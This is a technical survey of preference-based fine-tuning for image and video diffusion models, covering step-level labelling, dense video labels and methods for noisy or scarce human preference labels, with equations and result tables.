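Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, define the value of a noisy image as the average reward of all the finished images that the sampler could make from it:

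$$r_t(c, x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(c, x_0) \mid c, x_t\big].$$

A label on two finished images compares only one of the many images that could have been made from each noisy image. Suppose images made from noisy image A score 6.0 on average and those made from noisy image B score 5.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. B's finished image will then win about 39% of the time, although A is the better starting point.

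Ren and colleagues show pairs of images whose ranking reverses between an intermediate step and the final image, on both an aesthetic score and ImageReward. These examples show that reversals happen, but not how often. In the example above, the errors are also random, so A still wins more often than B, and the correct ranking can be recovered from many draws.

Their other objection concerns the gradient. They analyse D3PO, an earlier method that generates two complete denoising paths, scores the final images with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to every step. Write $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ for the mean of the sampling step from $x_t$. If a change in the parameters moves both means in the same way, described by a matrix $J$, the update is proportional to

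$$J^\top\Big[(x^w_{t-1} - x^l_{t-1}) + \big(\mu_\theta(x^l_t) - \mu_\theta(x^w_t)\big)\Big].$$

The second difference points toward the dispreferred path. Suppose the preferred path has a mean of 5.0 and the sampler draws 5.1, while the dispreferred path has a mean of 3.0 and the sampler draws 3.2. The bracket is (5.1 − 3.2) − (5.0 − 3.0) = −0.1, so the update lowers the mean even though the preferred sample is higher.

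To fix this, Ren and colleagues draw both samples from the same noisy image, so the two means cancel and only $x^w_{t-1} - x^l_{t-1}$ remains. With or without a shared start, though, the bracket equals the difference between the random noise added to the two samples (0.1 and 0.2 in the example). The shared start mainly makes the label more informative, because this step's noise is then the only difference between the samples. With separate paths, the label largely reflects differences that existed before the step, so it is weak evidence of whether the step's noise was good or bad.

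The calculation applies only loosely to Diffusion-DPO, which adds noise to stored images instead of sampling paths.

### Labelling candidates from a shared start

Ren and colleagues' method, TailorPO, draws two candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from one noisy image. For each candidate, it predicts the clean image in a single step and scores the prediction with an ordinary reward model. It labels the higher-scoring candidate as preferred. After a DPO update, sampling continues from the preferred candidate. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues used 20 sampling steps and trained on five of them.

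Candidates with a shared start become very similar in the late steps, so a variant called TailorPO-G uses the reward model's gradient to push the preferred candidate toward a higher reward before the update. This requires a differentiable reward model.

Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO), the method of Liang and colleagues, draws a pool of candidates from one noisy image. It ranks them with a preference model that accepts noisy images, uses the best and worst as the training pair, and continues sampling from a random member of the pool. SPO skips the noisiest steps. On SDXL, candidates were too similar to compare after one denoising step, so SPO runs several before ranking them.

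The table gives SPO's results on SDXL, with PickScore and HPSv2 multiplied by 100.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 29.31 | 0.94 | 6.02 |
| SPO | 23.06 | 31.80 | 1.08 | 6.36 |

SPO raised the aesthetic score by 0.41, compared with 0.07 for Diffusion-DPO. But SPO also trains on images the model has just generated, whereas the Diffusion-DPO model learned from stored images made by other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. PickScore is not an independent measure, because SPO's preference model started as a copy of it. Liang and colleagues say that SPO does little to improve prompt following. SPO also needs random sampling steps, so it does not apply directly to deterministic flow-matching models.

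TailorPO's component tests separate the effects better. Ren and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise an aesthetic score on 45 simple animal prompts. Step-level ranking alone raised the score from 5.79 to 6.40. D3PO, which uses the final order at every step, reached 6.46 in the main comparison. Adding the shared start to step-level ranking raised the score to 6.69, and adding gradient guidance raised it to 6.78. Correcting the order at each step therefore did not beat D3PO by itself, as we would expect if the label carries little information about the current step unless the candidates share a start.

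### A second look at the step reward

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, also reject the assumption that the final order holds at every step. They rely on the SPO and TailorPO papers for this and do not test it again. They add an objection to the reward that replaced this assumption, the score of a predicted clean image, because it reflects everything that has happened since the start of sampling. They propose to reward a step by the change in that score.

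This correction should not affect the labels. Both candidates come from the same noisy image, so measuring the change subtracts the same number from both scores and leaves their order unchanged. Yet Wu, Huang and colleagues report higher scores with the new reward (last row below). The models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each column shows the score that the model was trained to raise.

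| Training | Aesthetic, animals | ImageReward, animals | Aesthetic, Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.65 | 5.28 | 0.14 |
| D3PO | 6.46 | 0.95 | 5.47 | 0.16 |
| TailorPO | 6.66 | 1.20 | 5.44 | 0.16 |
| TailorPO-G | 6.96 | 1.26 | 5.58 | 0.25 |
| Revised step reward | 7.28 | 1.39 | 5.71 | 0.29 |

The earlier methods' results on animal prompts are identical to those Ren and colleagues published, so the improvement on these prompts may come from a difference in implementation.

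The Pick-a-Pic columns are more informative about step labels. On these harder prompts, TailorPO did no better than D3PO on the aesthetic score or ImageReward, but it scored higher on HPSv2 (24.93 against 24.11) and PickScore (20.02 against 19.67). Ren and colleagues' own Pick-a-Pic experiment was more favourable to TailorPO, which had an aesthetic score of 6.05 against 5.51 for Diffusion-DPO. But TailorPO was trained directly on that score, while Diffusion-DPO learned from general human choices.

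Wu, Huang and colleagues found that the probability of dispreferred steps rose during D3PO training. They added a penalty for this, which raised the aesthetic score on animal prompts from 7.28 to 7.80. The penalty changes the shape of the loss, so this gain is not evidence about whether a preference between finished images holds at each step.

### Who can judge a noisy image?

Reward models such as ImageReward learned from finished images, so TailorPO scores a predicted clean image instead of the noisy one. This prediction is an average over the possible outcomes and tends to be blurry at high noise. Ren and colleagues compared the predictions' scores with the average score of 100 finished images per noisy image. At step 12, with 12 of the 20 steps remaining, the aesthetic score was off by 5.5% on average, or about 0.3 points on a score near 6. The error fell to 1.3% with four steps remaining.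 For a model trained on 40,000 samples, the error at step 12 was 13.3%. They did not check steps 16 and 20, which TailorPO also trains on.

Ren and colleagues argue that small errors rarely change the order of two candidates. This is plausible if both predictions are off by a similar amount, but two candidates from the same noisy image may differ by less than the error. They do not measure how often the order is correct.

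SPO's judge must be trained on noisy images before it can label them. Liang and colleagues took more than 580,000 human-labelled pairs of finished images, added equal noise to both images in each pair and trained the judge to predict the original label. This training relies on the assumption SPO was meant to avoid, that a preference between two finished images also holds for their noisy versions. The assumption does less harm here because a model trained on many such pairs can estimate how likely a noisy image is to end up preferred. But the images in a training pair often had different layouts, whereas SPO later uses the judge to compare nearly identical candidates.

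*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) builds the judge from parts of a diffusion model, which already processes noisy latent images. The paper claims that this makes training 2.5 to 28 times faster than existing preference methods.

Models trained with any of these methods can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. When Ren and colleagues rewarded images for compressing well as JPEG files, the models learned to produce blank backgrounds under both TailorPO and the earlier methods.

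### Using a worse prompt instead of a judge

Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, avoid both human labels and reward models. Their method, DDSPO, makes a degraded prompt $c^-$ by deleting 40% to 70% of the words or word pieces in the original prompt $c$. The reference model generates an image from each prompt, and training adds noise to both. The targets are the reference model's own predictions under the two prompts, instead of the noise that training added:

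$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDSPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[&\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t,c^-)-\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,c)\|^2 \\ &+ \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t,c^-)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t,c)\|^2\big]\Big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

The first squared distance keeps the tuned model close to the reference on the preferred image. Its gradient is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so the first update comes entirely from the second distance, which pushes the tuned model's prediction away from the prediction for the degraded prompt. At each step and location, this initial push is proportional to the difference between the two predictions, so it is zero wherever the missing words make no difference. DDSPO still assumes that the fuller prompt is the better guide at every step.

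Kim and colleagues compared this loss with Diffusion-DPO on the same automatically generated pairs, using 200,000 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.02 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.39 |

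Diffusion-DPO achieved about three quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval and 85% of its gain on T2I-CompBench, another test of whether images match their prompts. Most of the benefit therefore came from how Kim and colleagues built the pairs, and a smaller part from the stepwise targets. DDSPO also moved the model away from real images less than Diffusion-DPO did.

DDSPO also raised GenEval from 0.681 to 0.727 on SANA, a flow-matching model. It is less effective for aesthetics. On SDXL, with prompts that a language model had rewritten to make the images less attractive, DDSPO raised HPSv2 from 27.89 to 28.78, while SPO reached 29.21.

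DDSPO needs two generated images per prompt and five network predictions per pair, one more than Diffusion-DPO. A version that reduces computation by reusing images from unrelated prompts instead of generating dispreferred ones lowers the GenEval score from 0.505 to 0.489.

### A defect in one part of an image

An image can lose a comparison because of one bad hand. Diffusion-DPO then raises the denoising error on the whole image, including the parts that look fine. It also lowers the error on the preferred image, but this may not cancel the increase even where the two images have the same content, because the network's prediction at one location depends on the whole image and can change with a defect elsewhere.

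Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, measured this effect on FLUX.1-dev. They encoded 5,195 real images as latents of 128 by 128 positions and blurred a central patch of 32 by 32 (6.25% of the area). They added the same noise to the sharp and blurred versions and compared the velocity errors at each position. The blurred version had a higher error even outside the patch, and the gap grew with the strength of the blur.

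The gradient of a squared error grows with the size of the error. Suppose that at a position outside the patch, where the correct prediction is 0, the model predicts 0.30 on the sharp version and 0.32 on the blurred one. Descent on the sharp version's error pulls toward 0 with a slope of 0.60, and ascent on the blurred version's error pushes away from 0 with a slope of 0.64. If the same parameters control both predictions, the stronger push away from 0 makes both worse. This is a local version of the problem Fu and colleagues found for whole images, where both errors rise while the margin widens.

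Wu, Kag and colleagues conclude that DPO makes the model unlearn good regions. Their experiment measures errors without training a model, so it shows that the conditions for such damage exist, but not whether the damage occurs or how large it would be. A higher error at a position also does not guarantee a larger parameter gradient. The effect should be strongest for nearly identical pairs. TailorPO and SPO also compare similar samples, but they feed the network one shared noisy image, so a defect in one candidate cannot distort the prediction for that candidate.

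### Comparing videos second by second

A judgement of a whole video may not hold at every moment, because one clip may be better than another in its first second and worse in its third. Annotators also tend to choose clips with little motion, since current models make fewer visible mistakes in them. DPO on such labels teaches the model to reduce motion.

To keep motion from deciding the comparison, Wu, Kag and colleagues mix two copies of a real video with different noise samples and denoise both. Each mixture is 65% to 80% noise, which leaves enough of the original to keep the movement the same while the details vary. They call ordinary DPO on these aligned pairs StructuralDPO.

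DenseDPO uses the same kind of pair but has annotators compare each one-second segment. With $l_f = 1$ if the first clip is better in segment $f$, $-1$ if the second is better and 0 for a tie, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DenseDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_f l_f\big[d_f(x^0_t) - d_f(x^1_t)\big]\Big)\right],$$

where $x^0$ and $x^1$ are the two clips and $d_f$ is the difference between the tuned and reference models' velocity errors on that segment. Tied segments drop out. The paper's sample code differs slightly, in that it applies the logistic function to each frame separately and then averages.

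In more than 60% of the labelled pairs, one clip was preferred in some segments and the other clip in different segments, so any single label for the pair would have been wrong for at least one second of the video. This is the most direct measurement of how often a judgement of the whole fails for a part, but it comes from aligned videos and does not cover regions of a still image.

The table gives scores from VisionReward, a video reward model, on 128 prompts with difficult motion.

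| Training | Prompt match | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| StructuralDPO | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

Aligned pairs recovered about four fifths of the motion that ordinary DPO had lost, but they lowered quality somewhat. Wu, Kag and colleagues attribute the drop to less varied pairs and to the model unlearning good regions. Segment labels recovered the quality and the rest of the motion. When the team reduced each pair's segment labels to a single majority vote, visual quality fell back to 0.342, so the benefit came from the finer labels rather than from more careful annotators.

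DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs and the other two methods used 30,000, but annotation took about as long because each DenseDPO pair needed several judgements. Doubling the number of segment labels raised visual quality to 0.395, and halving it lowered visual quality to 0.305. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered visual quality only slightly, to 0.368, while flipping 40% lowered it to 0.250. In a smaller test with 5,000 pairs, half-second segments performed about as well as one-second segments but took twice as much labelling.

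Labelling a video in shorter segments makes the judge's task easier, unlike labelling separate noise levels, which makes it harder. A one-second segment is still an ordinary video, and the general-purpose model GPT o3 agreed with human labels on 70.0% of such segments but only 53.5% of whole five-second clips. A majority vote over its segment judgements raised agreement on whole clips to 70.6%. DenseDPO trained on o3's labels reached a visual quality of 0.368, close to the 0.376 from human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos. One second is too short to judge a cartwheel or a tennis stroke, and o3 made mistakes on such movements.

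Automatic judges can also show the same bias toward slow clips. Wu, Kag and colleagues compared videos with frozen versions, in which a single frame was repeated for five seconds. VisionReward's overall score favoured the frozen version about 70% of the time, compared with about 18% for VideoReward, which weights its separate quality scores equally. The results table uses VisionReward's separate scores, which avoids the weighting that Wu, Kag and colleagues blame for the bias.

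DenseDPO divides a video into time segments, not regions within the frame, so a badly generated hand still affects the label for everything else in the same second. Wu, Kag and colleagues suggest that per-pixel labels would be ideal but did not collect any.

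## What happens when labels are noisy, divided or scarce?

The DPO loss treats each label as one noisy reading of a preference that everybody shares. A pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 normally carries only one user's choice, which can mislead training under four conditions:

- The label is a mistake. The user misread the prompt or clicked carelessly, and would choose differently on a second look.
- The user has a minority taste. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, showed one Pick-a-Pic pair to 25 people, and 18 of them preferred the image that the dataset records as the loser.
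- The images are nearly tied, so the choice could easily have gone the other way.
- There are too few labels. Even accurate ones then leave many kinds of prompts and images uncovered.

When a label goes against the majority, we can't tell from that single label whether the annotator made a mistake or has a minority taste. Correcting the label helps everyone if it was a mistake, but if it reflects a minority taste, overruling it makes the model worse for the people who hold that taste.

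### How flipped labels limit the margin

Suppose everyone agrees which image in a pair is better, but random errors flip 20% of the labels. Write $m$ for the scaled margin in favour of the better image. The expected loss is

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

It is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, which gives $m = \log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. More generally, if people choose the better image with probability $p$ and errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the best margin is

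$$m^* = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}, \qquad p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With 20% flips, $p'$ cannot exceed 0.8, so log 4 is the largest margin that the data can support.

| Lead in true reward | Better image chosen, no flips | Better image chosen, 20% flips | Best scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

Random flips shrink the margins but keep their order, so the ideal model still ranks every pair correctly.

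The limit comes from how DPO weights its gradient. At a scaled margin of 3, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.95. If 20% of labels are flipped, they push the margin down with a force of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, while the correct labels push it up with a force of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The two forces balance at a scaled margin of log 4, where each equals 0.16.

This balance requires many labels on the same pair, or on pairs that the network treats alike. If each pair has only one label, a large network can fit each label separately and push the margin above log 4. If it reaches a scaled margin of 5 in the labelled direction on every pair, including those with flipped labels, its training loss is 0.007. A model that cannot distinguish flipped labels from correct ones can get no lower than 0.50. If the large network also gave new pairs a margin of 5, always in favour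 of the better image, its average loss on labels with the same flip rate would be 1.01, worse than the 0.69 of an untuned model.

A variant called conservative DPO imposes the limit on each pair separately. It gives weight $1-\omega$ to the recorded label and weight $\omega$ to its reverse, so with $\omega = 0.2$ the loss is lowest when a pair's implicit reward margin is log 4. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that sets $\omega$ from PickScore. If the image labeled as preferred scores 0.01 higher than the other, $\omega$ is 0.27. If it scores 0.01 lower, $\omega$ is 0.73, and training favors the other image despite the label.

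The same formula applies to a divided population. If 18 people in 25 prefer one image, the best single margin is log(18/7), or 0.94. This understates the majority's preference and contradicts the minority's.

### Finding labels that the majority would reject

Zhang and colleagues designed Adaptive-DPO to reduce the influence of both mistakes and minority tastes without new labels. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn the patterns shared by most examples before the exceptions. A label that differs from the partly trained model's prediction is therefore more likely to be an exception.

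The method compares $M$ versions of the model, namely the current one and moving averages of its earlier weights. Let $r_k$ be version $k$'s margin in the direction of the label. Two quantities describe the pair:

$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\, r_k), \qquad V = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(r_k - \bar r)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is a constant, set to 15. The value of $q$ is close to 1 when the versions reject the label, and $V$ is large when their margins differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues call these measures intra-annotator confidence and inter-annotator stability, although they compare versions of the model and involve no annotators.

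The product $u = qV$ then controls the loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[W \log\sigma(\beta r - \Gamma)\big], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+k_1 u}, \qquad \Gamma = k_2u^2 + c_2.$$

The weight $W$ reduces the influence of suspect pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, where $k_1 = 10$, a pair with $u = 0.01$ keeps 91% of its weight and a pair with $u = 0.45$ keeps 18%. The constant $k_2$ is negative, so $\Gamma$ requires a larger margin on pairs that look reliable.

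The drawback of multiplying the two measures is that $u$ can never exceed the variance $V$, since $q$ is never more than 1. Suppose every version's margin strongly contradicts a label, so $q$ is about 1, and the margins hardly differ, so $V$ is 0.001. The pair then keeps 99% of its weight, even though the label is probably wrong. The detector mainly picks out pairs on which the margin is unstable. It still works on average. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2, the share of flipped labels rose with $u$.

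Almost all of the benefit comes from $W$. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward was 0.16 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, 0.43 with the full method and 0.41 without $\Gamma$. The shape of $W$ mattered much more than $\Gamma$. Replacing $u$ with its square root lowered ImageReward to 0.21, and a sigmoid weight lowered it to 0.07, below ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Squaring $u$ lowered ImageReward to 0.37 but gave the best aesthetic and HPS scores.

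### Results with injected errors

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues flipped a random share of the Pick-a-Pic v2 labels before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also tested Robust-DPO, a method from language modelling that corrects the loss for a flip rate supplied by the user. The untuned model has an ImageReward of −0.15 and a PickScore of 20.58 on the same validation prompts. PickScore and HPS values in this section are multiplied by 100.

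| Added flips | ImageReward: DPO | Robust-DPO | Adaptive-DPO | PickScore: DPO | Robust-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 21.05 | 21.13 | 21.35 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 20.91 | 21.01 | 21.40 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 20.83 | 20.88 | 21.31 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 | 20.72 | 20.77 | 21.26 |

The true error rates are higher than the added ones because the original labels also contain errors. If 10% of those labels were already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the total to 26% rather than 30%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

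Much of the damage that flipped labels do to ordinary DPO seems to come from cancelling correct labels. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so each flipped label cancels one correct label. Flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% should therefore leave 80%, 60% and 40% of the original training signal. At those rates, DPO kept 65%, 48% and 32% of its gain in ImageReward, and 70%, 53% and 30% of its gain in PickScore. On SDXL it kept 78% of the ImageReward gain with 10% flips and 53% with 20%. The flips did slightly more harm than cancellation alone would cause, but there is little sign that the models memorised them. Training lasted fewer than two passes over the data.

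Adaptive-DPO kept 93%, 84% and 79% of its own, larger gain in ImageReward. But random flips are a favourable test for it, because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, and a flipped label on an obvious pair is easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that natural disagreement may depend on how hard the comparison is and on image quality.

### Results with the users' own labels

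The next table has no injected errors. It gives results on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts after training on the original labels.

| Training | SD 1.5 ImageReward | SD 1.5 PickScore | SDXL ImageReward | SDXL PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 20.66 | 0.57 | 22.16 |
| SFT | 0.33 | 20.98 | 0.61 | 22.40 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.23 | 21.23 | 0.86 | 22.66 |
| Robust-DPO | 0.24 | 21.21 | 0.90 | 22.73 |
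| Adaptive-DPO | 0.42 | 21.43 | 0.95 | 22.82 |

Adaptive-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on both models, but by much less on SDXL. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for random flips cannot handle natural disagreement. Their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly support this. On SDXL, though, Robust-DPO, which is one of these methods, improved ImageReward by 0.04 on these prompts, compared with 0.09 for Adaptive-DPO, and by 0.10 on a second set of prompts, compared with 0.11.

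It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from ignoring bad labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO scored higher on the validation prompts than DPO did on the original labels. Ignoring the added flips could at best match DPO's result on the original labels. Any gain beyond that must come from ignoring some of the users' own choices or from another effect of the reweighting, such as a change in the size of the updates. The advantage was less clear on the test prompts, where Adaptive-DPO with 30% flips had a slightly lower PickScore than DPO on the original labels (21.16 against 21.23).

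Zhang and colleagues also relabelled the dataset by majority vote among the original user and four models: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and an aesthetic score. Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained with Diffusion-DPO on the new labels, reached an ImageReward of 0.35 and a PickScore of 21.38. But the evaluation used the same four models, so the new labels trained the generator to raise the scores it was evaluated on. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the users' original labels were wrong.

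The same problem affects any claim about minority tastes. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS estimate an average preference, so a method that discards minority choices can score higher on them while producing worse images for the minority. Testing this would require people from both groups to judge the tuned model's images, but Zhang and colleagues report only automatic scores. Their survey of 25 people shows that tastes can divide on one pair but doesn't measure how common such pairs are.

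### Removing near ties

Near ties carry little information even when users make no mistakes. Detecting that people split 55 to 45 takes about 36 times as many labels as detecting a split of 80 to 20. Plain DPO still starts by weighting both kinds of pair equally.

Yang and colleagues found that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have a small difference in PickScore. In their examples of such pairs, the images usually differ only in style. Their filter, FiFA, gives every pair an importance score and keeps the highest:

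$$f = \big|r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big| + \alpha\,\text{quality}(c) + \gamma \log\|e_c - e_{\text{near}}\|.$$

The first term is the difference between the rewards that PickScore, the reward model $r$, predicts for the two images. The second is a language model's rating of the prompt from 0 to 10, with low ratings for typos, repetition and trivial requests, and zero for sexual or violent content. The third is the distance between the prompt's vector $e_c$ and that of one of its nearest neighbours, so it is larger for unusual prompts. Yang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5 and initially allowed at most five pairs per prompt.

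Because the first term is an absolute difference, FiFA does not use the human label. A pair gets the same score whether PickScore rates the user's chosen image far above or far below the rejected one. Removing near ties may still reduce labeling mistakes indirectly, since users are less likely to choose the worse image when the difference is obvious.

They kept 5,000 pairs, about 0.6% of the dataset. These are the results on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

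| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 20.82 | 26.26 | – |
| SD 1.5 | 850,000 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 56.2 |
| SD 1.5 | 5,000 (FiFA) | 21.64 | 26.95 | 13.6 |
| SDXL | None | 22.23 | 26.85 | – |
| SDXL | 850,000 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 1,760.4 |
| SDXL | 5,000 (FiFA) | 22.76 | 27.42 | 18.3 |

PickScore was used both to select the pairs and to score the results, so the human evaluation is more convincing. On 400 prompts, annotators preferred the FiFA version of SDXL in 54.8% of comparisons and the version trained on the full dataset in 37.0%. In another experiment, the result depended on the scoring model. SDXL trained on pairs selected from the HPSv2 dataset using HPSv2 had an HPSv2 score of 27.26, compared with 26.98 after training on the full dataset. But its PickScore was 22.24, lower than the 22.32 from full-dataset training and slightly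 below the untuned model's 22.28.

The training settings also differed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FiFA run used ten times the learning rate of the full-dataset run and a much smaller batch. These differences do not seem to explain the whole improvement, because randomly chosen subsets did worse than FiFA.

The reward difference accounted for most of FiFA's gain. Training on pairs with small differences gave the worst result, and removing the 10% of pairs with the largest differences before filtering clearly reduced performance. Prompt quality and diversity had little effect by themselves, but combining them with the reward difference helped slightly. FiFA also kept an advantage under the version of conservative DPO that uses PickScore to adjust each pair's target. Removing pairs with small differences therefore seems to help even when the loss already accounts for them.

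Prompt quality had a clearer effect on safety. After training on the full dataset, the model produced at least 30% more harmful images for each of three neutral prompts about women or girls, mostly because of nudity. It produced fewer than the untuned model when trained on the filtered data. So even labels that correctly record users' choices can train a model to behave undesirably.

When Yang and colleagues varied the number of selected pairs, performance improved up to 5,000 pairs and then declined. They explain that smaller sets cover too few prompts and images and cause overfitting, while larger sets add pairs with small reward differences or poor prompts. FiFA adds pairs in order of importance, so the average importance of the pairs falls as the set grows. The experiment therefore does not show whether performance would also decline if the additional pairs were as good as the first 5,000.

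### A few human labels and many from a machine

When human labels are scarce, a vision-language model can label additional pairs cheaply. But its errors are systematic, so adding more of its labels does not average them out. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for these errors with a method from causal inference. The main experiments use FiFA's 5,000 pairs, with human labels on a random 1,250 and labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest.

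Write $L_i(z)$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$ under label $z$, with $z_i$ for the human label and $\hat z_i$ for the machine label. Of the $n$ pairs, $n_h$ have human labels. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}} L_i(\hat z_i) + \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human}} L_i(z_i) - \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human}} L_i(\hat z_i).$$

The first sum is the loss under machine labels for every pair, including those that also have human labels. The second sum adds the loss under human labels, and the third subtracts the loss under machine labels on the same pairs. Together, the last two sums estimate how far the machine labels distort the loss. Suppose the average loss under machine labels is 0.60 on all pairs. On the pairs with human labels, the average is 0.66 under human labels and 0.58 under machine labels. The correction is then 0.08, and the corrected loss is 0.68.

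The two sums with machine labels cancel on average, which leaves the loss that human labels on every pair would have given. This holds however bad the machine is, under two conditions:

- The pairs with human labels must be a random sample of the whole set. If people labelled only the easy pairs, the correction would not apply to the hard ones. Known differences in the chance of being labelled can be handled with separate weights for each pair.
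- The machine must not have learned from the human labels used in the correction. Otherwise it could reproduce them, and the correction would shrink to zero even if the machine were poor on other pairs.

The result is unbiased only relative to DPO on human labels, so the annotators' mistakes and the error from replacing the likelihood remain.

Pham and colleagues show that the loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with altered targets. A pair without a human label has the machine label as its target, and a pair with one has

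$$\hat z_i + \frac{n}{n_h}(z_i - \hat z_i).$$

When people label a quarter of the pairs, the factor $n/n_h$ is 4. Suppose the correct label for four similar pairs is 1, but the machine label is always 0, and a person has labelled one of the four. That pair gets a target of 4 and the others get 0, so the average target is 1, the correct label.

With a target of 4, however, the gradient with respect to the scaled margin is $\sigma(m) - 4$, which stays between −4 and −3 no matter how large the margin becomes. The loss therefore has no lower bound, like the signed loss that damaged Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in Han and colleagues' experiments. Similar pairs with machine labels push the margin in the opposite direction, but only to the extent that the network treats the pairs alike. Qwen's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs, so roughly 250 of the 1,250 pairs would have targets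 of 4 or −3.

The reported runs do not show a collapse. The next two tables give PickScore on PartiPrompts, a varied set of prompts, and HPSv2 on its own benchmark.

| Training | Human labels | Machine labels | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 HPSv2 | SDXL PickScore | SDXL HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,250 | 0 | 21.76 | 27.76 | 22.57 | 28.34 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 0 | 21.88 | 27.79 | 22.84 | 28.76 |
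| DPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.71 | 27.39 | 22.61 | 28.71 |
| DeDPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.91 | 27.80 | 22.83 | 28.76 |

DeDPO matched DPO trained on four times as many human labels. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding machine labels without DeDPO's correction was worse than leaving them out. The differences were smaller on another dataset, HPDv2, where DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels.

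### How good must the machine labels be?

Pham and colleagues compared several sources of labels for the other 3,750 pairs. In self-training, the model being tuned labels the pairs using its own margins, which breaks the independence condition. Another test used human labels with 20% flipped at random.

| Source of the other labels | Agreement with humans | SD 1.5 DPO | SD 1.5 DeDPO | SDXL DPO | SDXL DeDPO |
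|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | – | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |
| CLIP | About 50% | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
| Qwen | About 80% | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| Random flips | 80% | 21.49 | 21.72 | – | – |

CLIP's labels agreed with people about as often as coin flips would. In theory, DeDPO gains nothing from such labels and should do no better than DPO on the 1,250 human labels alone. On SDXL, both reached a PickScore of 22.57, as expected. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, though, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels and 21.91 with Qwen's, compared with 21.76 for DPO on the human labels alone. Most of DeDPO's advantage there seems to have little to do with the accuracy of the machine labels. The near-random labels on 3,750 extra pairs may have helped by keeping the margins close to zero, which would prevent overfitting to the 1,250 human-labeled pairs. The large targets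 may also have acted like a higher learning rate.

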